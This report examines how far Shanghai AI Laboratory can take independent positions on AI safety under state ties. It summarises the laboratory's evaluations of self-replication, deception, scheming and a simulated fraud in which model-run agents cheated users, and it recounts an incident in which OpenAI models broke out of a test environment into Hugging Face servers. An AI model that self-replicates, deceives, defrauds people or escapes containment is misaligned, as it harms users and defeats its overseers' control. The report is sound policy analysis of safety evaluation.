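The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that the word is also part of the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity, and that balancing 安全 and development is one of Xi Jinping's core messages. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that "control" is also ambiguous in Chinese policy documents, where it sometimes means the government's control over how people develop and use AI, and sometimes people's control over an AI system.

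A censor and a scientist who worries about losing control of AI can both call for more 安全 and want quite different things, because they may disagree about what counts as a failure. A chatbot that repeats a banned political claim is a failure of 安全 for the censor, but it has nothing to do with frontier AI risk. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent fails in both senses.

The laboratory itself works on several versions of the idea:

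- FLAMES, a set of tests for Chinese-language models, covers legality and "essential traditional Chinese values" such as harmony. Under safety, it even checks whether a model claims to have feelings.
- SALAD-Bench covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, as well as psychological manipulation.
- The demonstration on the laboratory's Dandelion governance platform uses 安全 for a model's resistance to common technical attacks.

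A general statement from the laboratory in favor of 安全 is therefore weak evidence about its views on frontier risk. Its tests are better evidence, because researchers have to specify what they count as dangerous.

### Choosing which risks to study

The best evidence is a long risk analysis from July 2025. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's researchers tested models in seven areas:

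- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- AI that does AI research without proper control
- self-replication, in which an AI agent copies itself to other machines
- collusion between AI agents

This agenda goes well beyond what China's rules required of developers. According to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's Carnegie Endowment study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), the 2023 rules on generative AI made companies carry out evaluations, but these focused mainly on politically sensitive content. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the risks and methods on the laboratory's list as converging with those of British and American evaluators. The laboratory's researchers also used Inspect, the British AI safety institute's testing software.

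The researchers also seem not to have waited for official instructions. An early draft of a Chinese technical standard for generative AI mentioned deception by AI and the production of biological weapons as long-term risks. In May 2024, officials published the first draft of a more authoritative national version, which left long-term risks out. The laboratory's researchers kept working on them, with a new version of SALAD-Bench that June and the seven-area analysis a year later. This is only moderate evidence of freedom, because leaving a topic out of a standard doesn't forbid work on it.

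None of the seven areas covers a government's own use of AI, such as in mass surveillance or weapons. American AI companies also mostly leave these uses out of their frontier risk frameworks, so the gap doesn't show that anyone in Shanghai ruled them out. But a study of surveillance would be an unusually good test of the laboratory's freedom, given its past ties to SenseTime.

The next version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), which Zhou co-authored, reports new tests in five of the areas but none on biological and chemical weapons or collusion. The reason is unclear, but the researchers may simply have put their effort into AI agents, which had improved quickly.

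### Unwelcome results about named developers

The 2025 analysis is based on a risk management framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that describes itself as an independent social enterprise. The framework sorts models into three zones. Green models are safe enough for routine use, yellow models need stronger safeguards, and developers of red models must suspend development or deployment until the risk is under control.

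The researchers applied this to 18 models from seven developers. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the other ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Several of Alibaba's Qwen models fell into the yellow zone for self-replication, which the researchers called a "concrete and present risk". Most models from Meta and Anthropic stayed in the green zone. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because a proprietary model that runs on its developer's servers doesn't have to copy its own files. But this should have made copying easier for Anthropic's models, so it doesn't obviously explain why Alibaba's were rated riskier.

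DeepSeek came off badly in a simulation of fraud on a social network. Ten malicious agents, all running the model under test, tried to cheat 100 simulated users out of money. They could post in public, send private messages and coordinate with each other. The researchers measured success in two ways:

population rate = users defrauded ÷ all users

conversation rate = private conversations that ended in fraud ÷ all private conversations between users and malicious agents

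| Model | Population rate | Conversation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | 11% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-32b | 5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |

The researchers called DeepSeek-R1-0528 "the most dangerous" and noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused to take part. Their judgment is reasonable, since the population rate counts actual victims. If they had wanted to protect a Chinese company, they could instead have stressed the conversation rate, on which an American model did worst.

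The strongest evidence of independence in the laboratory's record is that it published harsh findings about DeepSeek and Alibaba in English under its own name. DeepSeek was an awkward company to criticize in 2025. Singer and colleagues recount that its chief executive met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping after its R1 model became famous that January. The laboratory also has ties to Alibaba, whose cloud business belongs to an evaluation group that the laboratory leads.

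The overall conclusion was milder. The researchers reported that no model had crossed a red line in any area, but they also explained that their self-replication tests could not assess the red line for that area, which would take much larger simulations and expert judgment. A reader who saw only the summary could be more reassured than the tests justify. Scientific papers often have this problem, and there is no sign that a sponsor asked for the milder conclusion.

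The update covered 13 models from ten developers, six of them Chinese companies. It dropped DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral but kept Alibaba despite its own bad results. DeepSeek was therefore probably dropped because of a change in which models seemed most relevant, not because of the earlier criticism. SenseTime appears in neither version, though its models may not have been prominent enough to include.

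None of these findings is about a sponsor. A study showing that the CAC's registration system lets dangerous models through would be a harder test of the laboratory's independence. The 2025 analysis comes fairly close, because Alibaba and DeepSeek both offer chatbots to the Chinese public and are therefore subject to that system. A reader could infer that official screening misses self-replication and organized fraud, but the researchers did not say so when discussing either test.

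### Holding back a model

The framework's red zone is the closest thing to a published rule for when a developer should stop. There is no public record of the laboratory applying it to its own models, since neither version of the analysis includes an Intern model. Timing can't fully explain the omission, because the second round of tests ended on 31 January 2026, well after the release of Intern-S1.

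The laboratory has at least given space to the argument over open release. In July 2026 it organized a science forum at the World AI Conference, with the Ministry of Science and Technology as the official guiding body. According to 龙 and 王 (2026), in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge University said there that the question was how to release models openly, not whether to. Mindermann proposed two measures:

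- Developers should remove the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from the training data, because a model that has learned it can't easily forget it.
- Cloud companies should check users' identities and allow only trusted people to use high-risk capabilities.

The laboratory could adopt the first measure and keep publishing its models. The second would be much harder to combine with open release, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without a cloud company. It is unclear whether the laboratory has adopted either.

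Concordia AI and Z.AI have since gone further in writing, with a new framework for frontier open-weight models. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, makes GLM-5.2, the starting point for one of the laboratory's own models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI, but none from the laboratory. The laboratory could still follow the framework, and it might have declined to take part for ordinary reasons such as lack of time.

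If the laboratory had quietly decided not to release a model, outsiders would probably never have heard about it. The lack of a known case is therefore weaker evidence than the lack of any published commitment, which would be easy to make and to find.

### Official safety roles

The laboratory has three formal roles in AI safety, which give it influence over rules and access to officials.

The laboratory leads the safety evaluation working group of the CAC-managed China Cyberspace Security Association. The group had 16 members in 2024, including China's national cyber emergency center, six universities and research institutions, large technology companies and a law firm. The group has worked on a guide to testing multimodal models, a procedure for evaluating generative AI and basic requirements for protecting personal information. It also holds regular meetings and technical seminars.

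*Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that the last two documents may supplement a national standard under which companies must assess their own services. If so, the laboratory helps fill in the details of a system mainly concerned with 安全 in the sense of security. The laboratory could use this role to add tests for weapons or loss of control, but the texts of the two documents don't appear to be public, so it is hard to tell whether the laboratory has tried.

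*Chinese AISI Counterparts* speculated that the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory, Shanghai AI Laboratory's joint project with the city, may have been a bid to become China's official AI safety institute. DigiChina reported that neither the joint laboratory nor its Beijing rival was on the list of members when CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, although Shanghai AI Laboratory was. It is unclear what the joint laboratory has produced or whether it has its own staff.

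CnAISDA is a network of eight institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and BAAI. It mainly represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes, and it also advises the government. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it was not set up to test models itself. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers, though an NDRC official had publicly confirmed that the government backed it.

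CnAISDA's website lists Zhou among the network's leaders. The members keep their separate identities, so the laboratory can publish work without the network's name. But Zhou presumably knows that a network that represents China abroad would be unlikely to want a leader who openly contradicted Chinese policy.

CnAISDA's founding document called for early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Five months later, the laboratory published its yellow lines, which it describes as early-warning indicators. The laboratory may have been carrying out the network's plan, or its staff may have helped put the idea into the document.

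### Zhou and the official line

Zhou came closest to disagreeing with state policy in early July 2024, at a forum on frontier AI safety during the World AI Conference. He said that safety technology was lagging behind capability and needed more investment. He called his proposal the "AI-45° Law", after the 45-degree line that represents equal progress on a graph of safety against capability. Researchers from the laboratory and Tsinghua later set out the idea in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024).

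The speech implied that the people who pay for AI, including the state, had their priorities wrong. But the principle itself was safe to propose, because China's final generative AI rules had already called for equal emphasis on development and 安全 in July 2023. Neither axis has an agreed unit, so it would also be impossible to show that officials who endorsed the principle had broken it.

Some of the thinking may have come from abroad. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* points out that Zhou's graph resembles one by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models.

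The table compares the laboratory's main statements with official ones. Several of the official statements come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American research institute that favors international limits on AI. The last comes from 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal.

| Date | The laboratory | Officials and official bodies |
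| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | | The science ministry publishes norms that call for AI to stay under human control |
| July 2023 | | New rules give development and 安全 equal weight; China's UN ambassador warns of risks "beyond human control" |
| Early July 2024 | Zhou proposes the AI-45° Law | |
| Mid-July 2024 | | A Party plenum calls for a system to supervise AI 安全 |
| September 2024 | | A national governance framework covers weapons and loss of control |
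| July 2025 | The laboratory publishes its framework and tests for deception and self-replication | Premier Li Qiang calls for global rules on AI |
| February 2026 | The laboratory updates its tests | |
| July 2026 | Zhou compares AI development to climbing a mountain | Xi calls for measures to "forestall loss of control" |
| November 2026 | | Qiushi warns that frontier models show signs of escaping human constraints |

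On general principles, the laboratory followed officials, who had called for human control of AI and for a balance between development and 安全 (safety or security) well before Zhou became director.

The laboratory and the Party leadership both addressed AI safety around the time of the 2024 plenum. Zhou gave his speech about two weeks before the plenum, but such decisions take months to draft, so the speech is unlikely to have caused this one. It is also unclear how much the speech and the decision had in common. The decision did not specify which AI risks it covered, and mentioned AI alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and international norms, but not to research on frontier safety technology, which a senior official from Jiangsu province mentioned in a later People's Daily article.

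The September 2024 framework, written by a national standards committee, was closer to the laboratory's concerns. It listed easier access to biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control among the risks. The laboratory had published tests on dangerous compounds that January, but the early draft of the generative AI standard had also mentioned biological weapons, so again neither side was clearly ahead.

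The laboratory did lead on measurement. Before its 2025 analysis, Chinese evaluators had done little on deception or uncontrolled AI research, and the official statements in the table contain no tests or thresholds. The laboratory published its own tests and thresholds, which made general worries specific enough for other researchers to check.

By July 2026, Zhou and the leadership sounded much alike. On 17 July, Xi warned at the World AI Conference about losing control of AI. Two days later, 范 and 江 published the interview in which Zhou praised the consistency of state policy. Zhou said people used to see development and safety as a tug of war, but he now preferred to compare them to climbing a mountain. He said climbers should make sure of their footing at every step, and shouldn't ignore danger to reach the top or stop climbing for the sake of safety.

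Zhou clearly meant more than cybersecurity. He separated the risks of AI as a tool, such as cyberattacks, from those of AI as a thinking agent, which he compared to a cute tiger cub that might turn on people once it grows up. But he did not repeat his 2024 complaint that safety was behind and needed more money. His mountain comparison instead fits the official formula of balancing development and 安全 almost perfectly. He could have become more cautious, or he could have been satisfied with what the government had done since 2024, and a short press interview is not enough to tell which.

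The laboratory's data fit the official account less well than its director's comments do. That same month, an OpenAI model and a more capable unreleased one broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. 钟言 (2026) blamed the incident on America's weak attention to safety in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on Qiushi's website. Yet a year earlier, the laboratory had found that some Chinese models did worse than American ones on self-replication and fraud. Those findings don't refute the commentary, because they came from different tests of older models, but they make it harder to treat loss of control as an American problem. The laboratory doesn't appear to have made this point itself.

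The Qiushi essay of November 2026 went further than anything the laboratory had concluded in 2025. 青原 wrote that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and might even threaten human survival. A shorter version on Qiushi's website repeated the warning on 27 November. The essay also called for firm red lines and for innovation and risk control to advance in step, which resembles the AI-45° Law. The resemblance isn't enough to show that Zhou influenced the essay, because the phrase could have come from the older official formula.

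The laboratory was testing for self-replication and deception 16 months before the Qiushi essay, so it can't have taken the subject from there. But a Chinese scientist who warns about losing control of AI can now cite the Party's journal. Such a warning carries less political risk than it did in 2024, so it is weaker evidence of independence.

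## Whether state ties constrain the laboratory's safety positions

Zhou Bowen and the Party leadership now talk about AI risk in much the same way, so Zhou's public statements are little help in predicting what the laboratory would do if it disagreed with the leadership. The laboratory's funding suggests it would stay quiet, but Chinese policy on frontier AI is still unsettled, so it may have more freedom than outsiders might assume.

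### The argument for constraint

The argument runs as follows:

1. The state pays for the laboratory and has a hand in choosing its leaders.
2. The state's first aim for AI is development.
3. Institutions that depend on the state this heavily avoid disagreeing with it in public.
4. The laboratory's safety positions therefore stay within official limits.

The city's funding of the laboratory is well documented, but the state's role in choosing its leaders is inferred from the Party's general control over senior appointments. Singer and colleagues describe a similar pattern at Chinese universities, where presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research in line with national goals. Officials probably take at least as much interest in who runs a laboratory that trains large models.

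The British and American governments also fund AI safety institutes, and state money alone doesn't stop those institutes from reaching their own conclusions. Researchers' independence also depends on where they can turn if they lose that money. A British scientist who falls out with a ministry can go to a newspaper, an opposition politician or a private foundation, whereas in China most of the alternatives also answer to the Party.

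There is also good evidence that China puts development ahead of safety. In a 2025 article for AI Frontiers, the same researchers concluded that frontier safety was a secondary priority in China's policy at home and abroad. CnAISDA's name is a small illustration, since "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese, perhaps because the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

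Local officials have their own reasons to favor growth. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the Asia Society's collection of expert notes on the World AI Conference, lists four measures of success for China's regional leaders: jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A new model from the laboratory helps with innovation and perhaps with growth, while a paper on deception by AI does much less for an official's career unless it brings the city prestige.

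The best reply is that officials who want AI to succeed also want to avoid disasters. In April 2025, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group of about two dozen people, held a study session on AI. According to Singer and colleagues, the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Development and safety goals therefore often align. They conflict when safety has drawbacks, such as a late release or a bad result for a favored company, and the laboratory's independence would matter most in these cases.

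### Self-censorship among scholars

The premise about avoiding public disagreement needs the most support, and most of the evidence is about people in other fields.

Scholars at Risk's *Obstacles to Excellence* describes how state and university authorities in mainland China have banned research and discussion on some topics, monitored academics, restricted travel and in some cases prosecuted people. According to the report, people have lost their posts because of the monitoring, and others have censored themselves. Jiang, who interviewed ten professors in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, describes how the Party also uses student informants to keep ideological control over teachers. The sample is small, but Jiang points out that there is little systematic evidence on scholars who work inside China.

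The larger surveys cover people who study China from outside the country. Greitens and Truex surveyed more than 500 for *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2019), most of them at American institutions. Ito, Lim and colleagues conducted a similar survey in Japan for *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (2026), and 362 of the 574 researchers they approached gave usable answers. About 98 (27.1 percent) reported problems with their research, such as being refused access to archives, and self-censorship was widespread. The response rate was 63 percent, compared with 29 percent in the earlier survey, so the Japanese results are less likely to come mainly from people with a grievance.

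Neither group surveyed closely resembles AI researchers in Shanghai. A professor in Tokyo can upset Chinese officials and keep a job, while a researcher at the laboratory might not, which suggests that the surveys understate self-censorship at the laboratory. But scholars of China often study politics and recent history, which officials guard much more closely than computer science, and this suggests that the surveys overstate it. No survey of Chinese AI researchers could be found to settle the question.

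Scientists can become cautious without being threatened, because those whom officials consult and fund already have something to lose. An article in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Summer 2015 Bulletin* (2015) observed that Chinese professors had stayed "conspicuously compliant" since the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, while villagers, workers and the middle class protested about land, wages and pollution. The writer rejected the idea that Chinese academics are passive by nature. If they are responding to their circumstances instead, rewards could matter as much as punishment.

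There is also evidence that state ties leave some room for independent positions. Times Higher Education's *Chinese academics promote dissent despite crackdown* (2017) reports on a study of "obedient autonomy", in which scholars accept the formal rules but still encourage critical thinking among their students. AI scientists have also publicly warned about AI's dangers. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, whom Xi Jinping has praised in an open letter, told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we are going to be eliminated" if people do nothing about AI. The laboratory itself published harsh results about DeepSeek and Alibaba.

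The evidence suggests that institutions like the laboratory avoid contradicting the authorities but have a good deal of freedom to say worrying things about AI itself. Yao warned about a technology and the laboratory criticized companies, but neither said that an official or a policy had failed. The broader claim that dependent institutions avoid all public disagreement is therefore too strong.

### The argument for latitude

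The case for more freedom has four premises:

1. Official policy on frontier AI risk is unsettled, which leaves room for different views.
2. Experts close to the government can change its policy from inside.
3. The laboratory has no shareholders who press for early release.
4. Technical findings are less sensitive than political ones.

If all four hold, the laboratory can form its own views on frontier risk, publish many of them and sometimes persuade officials.

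Policy seems unsettled. Graylin left the 2026 World AI Conference with the impression that Chinese regulators still care mainly about controlling information, and that AI developers treat safety as a matter of compliance. Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control were "unlikely to gain traction", and thought that cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. Triolo, who attended the same conference and wrote another part of the same report, thought that Chinese thinking on safety had advanced a lot in a year. Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking, and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me".

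Graylin and Triolo may disagree partly because they met different people. Graylin cites developers and contacts close to the regulators, while Triolo describes panels and private meetings on safety. Other evidence tends to support Triolo's account. Sheehan reports that a second version of the national framework on AI risk, published in 2025 by two bodies under the CAC, pays significant attention to loss of human control, and that officials now use it as a plan for new technical standards. The Qiushi essay on threats to human survival appeared four months after the conference.

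Even if Graylin is right, the point is mostly about influence, since the laboratory could be free to warn about loss of control and still persuade nobody. The prospect of being ignored might push researchers towards subjects that officials prefer, but there is little sign of this so far. The laboratory's February 2026 tests covered deception and self-replication but not biological or chemical weapons. If it were tailoring its work to the preferences Graylin describes, it would more likely have covered the weapons and left out deception and self-replication.

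Unsettled policy can also make researchers more careful, because those who don't know what is allowed may avoid anything that might not be. The effect probably depends on the kind of work. A test of self-replication has many foreign precedents, and officials have named the general problem themselves. A paper arguing that China should stop releasing its strongest models openly would be much riskier, especially after Xi praised open source at the conference.

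### Influence from inside

Singer and colleagues see the creation of CnAISDA as a success for "policy entrepreneurs", by which they mean experts who promote an idea inside the system until officials adopt it. In their account and Sheehan's, it happened roughly like this:

1. From 2023, prominent Chinese scientists signed international statements on extreme AI risks and attended foreign meetings about them.
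2. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, which gave these scientists a model to point to.
3. Foreign contacts told China in 2024 that it would need an institute of its own even to be considered for a new international network. Experts who cared about safety began to press the government for one.
4. Parts of the bureaucracy competed to own the new body. Officials settled on an association of existing institutions, so they didn't have to pick a winner.

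The experts succeeded by linking their concern to the government's existing desire for a place in international discussions. Other Chinese institutions close to the state have also promoted AI safety. Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* describes a June 2024 report by a research academy under the industry ministry, which called AI a "sword of Damocles" and cited Geoffrey Hinton's fear of an AI takeover as a reason to evaluate models. The report appeared a month before the Party plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety.

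But the government gave up very little for CnAISDA, which brought no binding rules for developers. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mostly to take part in global discussions, and in 2025 they still described concern about frontier risk as a minority position in Chinese AI policy. Sheehan adds that, more generally, the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, while those with power often have little experience of foreign contacts or interest in them. Zhou might be a partial exception, having lectured the city's Party leaders in August 2026.

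Influence gained by advising officials can also reduce independence. An adviser keeps access by being useful and discreet, and might lose it by criticizing officials publicly. The laboratory could therefore be improving Chinese policy privately while its public statements become blander. That might well be the best way to reduce risk in China, but outsiders couldn't distinguish it from obedience. It also wouldn't amount to an independent safety position, because it would stay private.

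### Pressure without shareholders

The laboratory has no known shareholders, so it has one less reason to release a model before testing it properly. Its leaders can also justify a long safety project more easily, since it doesn't have to lead to a product.

But the laboratory faces other pressures. A new model is an easy result to show the city's evaluators. Researchers want to publish before their competitors do. Triolo also describes the laboratory as partly commercial, although it is unclear how much of its income comes from companies.

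Competition between cities could help safety as well as hurt it. When Beijing and Shanghai were competing in 2024 for the role of national safety institute, Shanghai's leaders had a reason to want their laboratory to be good at safety research. Such support lasts only as long as the role is worth competing for, and the central government's choice of an association probably made it less valuable.

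### When a technical subject becomes political

Technical findings are usually less sensitive than political ones, but this can change quickly, as it did with Chinese research on the coronavirus. On 25 March 2020, a team managing public opinion for the epidemic taskforce of the State Council, China's cabinet, held a meeting. Radio Free Asia's *China Issues Strict Curbs on Coronavirus Research* quotes a notice on the website of Fudan University in Shanghai that cited this meeting and required papers about the virus to be reviewed.

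According to Nature's *China is tightening its grip on coronavirus research* (2020), notices from at least two universities required researchers to get permission from the university's academic committee and from the science or education ministry before submitting papers on the origin of the virus to journals. A London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2020) reports that officials would assess a paper's "academic value" and whether the timing was right. The universities later took the notices down.

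Several Chinese scientists told Nature that they welcomed the rules because researchers had been posting poor studies of the virus online. That plausibly explains the rules in part, but not why officials would judge the timing of a paper or why the order came from a team that manages public opinion.

The nearest equivalent of the coronavirus pandemic in AI would be a serious accident involving a Chinese model. Simulated tests of a model's behaviour would perhaps remain acceptable, but a study of who was responsible could need approval from several offices. The laboratory's academic committees might offer little protection, since the coronavirus rules made universities' own academic committees the first stage of review. However, the pandemic was an exceptional emergency and is a poor guide to how officials treat AI research in ordinary times.

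The argument that state ties constrain the laboratory is mostly compatible with the argument that they leave it room for independent positions. The laboratory can have plenty of room to study frontier risk because official limits are currently wide, yet have no means of resisting if officials narrow them. The main disagreement is about what would happen then, which depends partly on whether anything protects the laboratory's right to publish.

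### Publication rights at Anthropic and OpenAI

American AI companies have recently given outside evaluators written rights to publish. The evaluators' position is similar to the laboratory's, since they may need to publish bad news about an organization that controls their access.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR in *An update on independent evaluators*. Сизов (2026) reports the main terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the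 redacted information.

METR had already done this in a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. It read the full version of the report and judged the company's redactions on four criteria, including their scope and the reasons given for them (METR, 2026).

In a later dispute, the right to publish let METR correct Anthropic's public account, although readers didn't get to see most of the evidence. Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

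A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. One assessor, Transluce, set out in advance what it expected to publish from its six-week project and the conditions its staff would work under, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

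Another of the four, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a right to explain publicly how OpenAI has limited the group's work, which it calls "meta-transparency". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the project so much that the group might not be able to reach a definite finding. Apollo can't force OpenAI to give it more access, but because it disclosed the limits, readers know not to treat an inconclusive result as reassurance.

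These protections have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's terms fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The terms Anthropic published a month later answer part of this criticism, but METR's access still depends on the company's consent.

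### State institutes and changes of government

State AI safety institutes are closer to the laboratory in one respect, since a government pays for them and can change their purpose. The clearest example is the United States, where President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. The founding director of the US AI Safety Institute resigned soon afterwards, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

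The institute survived, and Singer and colleagues report that it kept many of its core functions. Its international work was less secure. The United States had pledged $11 million to a network of safety institutes, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration largely dismantled. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Dependence on a government's priorities is therefore not unique to China. The main difference is how much outsiders can see. The American changes were public, so anyone could compare the institute's old and new aims. If Shanghai's leaders told the laboratory to drop a line of research, the only public sign might be a missing chapter in its next set of tests, which could also have an innocent explanation.

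### Does the laboratory have similar protection?

We found no published rule that lets the laboratory's researchers release a safety result without approval from above, or say publicly that someone blocked one. Such rules could exist internally, but officials would have more reason to follow a public rule because breaking it would risk embarrassment.

Several features of the laboratory offer weaker protection:

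- Multi-year funding, if the laboratory has it, would make a sudden cut after one unwelcome paper less likely. It wouldn't protect the laboratory when the contract came up for renewal.
- Academic committees could defend a safety project, but they have no known power over publication.
- Papers and code that the laboratory posts abroad are hard to withdraw, because other people keep copies. This protects published work only.
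- Its partner on the risk framework, Concordia AI, could in principle publish alone. But Concordia AI is in Beijing and faces many of the same pressures.

The laboratory has one advantage over METR and Apollo. Many of the Chinese models it tests have open weights, so it can download them without the developer's agreement. Alibaba couldn't have stopped the 2025 findings about self-replication by withdrawing access. For closed models, the laboratory does need the developer's agreement. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand a closed model from a Chinese company before release, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions.

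Anthropic also says that independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. By a similar standard, the laboratory is reasonably well placed to assess OpenAI or Mistral, but badly placed to assess a company that Shanghai's government has invested in. It is worst placed to assess its own Intern models, for which it would need an outside group with a written right to publish.

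### Observations that would tell the two arguments apart

Another speech in favor of safety would prove very little, because both arguments predict it. The observations below would be more informative.

| Observation | Argument it would support | Main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The laboratory publishes a finding against a model that the state favors | Latitude | Officials may have approved it in private |
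| It delays an Intern release and gives a safety reason | Latitude | New export rules may be the real cause |
| A safety paper disappears soon after it comes out | Constraint | The researchers may have found a mistake |
| It drops a risk from its tests just after officials turn against the subject | Constraint | The old test may have become too easy |
| It publishes a rule that protects researchers' right to release results | Latitude | Nobody may ever use the rule |

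DeepSeek would now be a good test case. Graylin reports that the company has become partly state-owned and is valued as a national champion, so a harsh finding about its models would be more awkward than it was in July 2025. The laboratory left DeepSeek out of its February 2026 update, probably for ordinary reasons. If a later update included DeepSeek's newest model and reported the results as bluntly as before, the argument that state ties constrain the laboratory would look weaker. A long absence from the updates would be harder to interpret, unless the laboratory kept testing less prominent Chinese models in the meantime.

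A delay in releasing an Intern model could reflect state controls rather than the laboratory's own safety judgement. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced Chinese models, although developers told Graylin that they felt no pressure to keep their weights private. If such controls were introduced, the laboratory might withhold a model to comply with them and describe the decision as caution. A delay would be much better evidence of an independent position if the laboratory had published the relevant threshold beforehand, reported that the model had crossed it and explained what would have to change before release. The evidence would be stronger still if the city had already announced a launch date.

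The hardest test of the laboratory's independence on safety would come if Chinese leaders lost interest in frontier risk, as officials in Washington did in 2025. If the laboratory then kept testing for self-replication, with as many staff and as much publicity as before, it would be hard to explain its safety work as a response to official demand.
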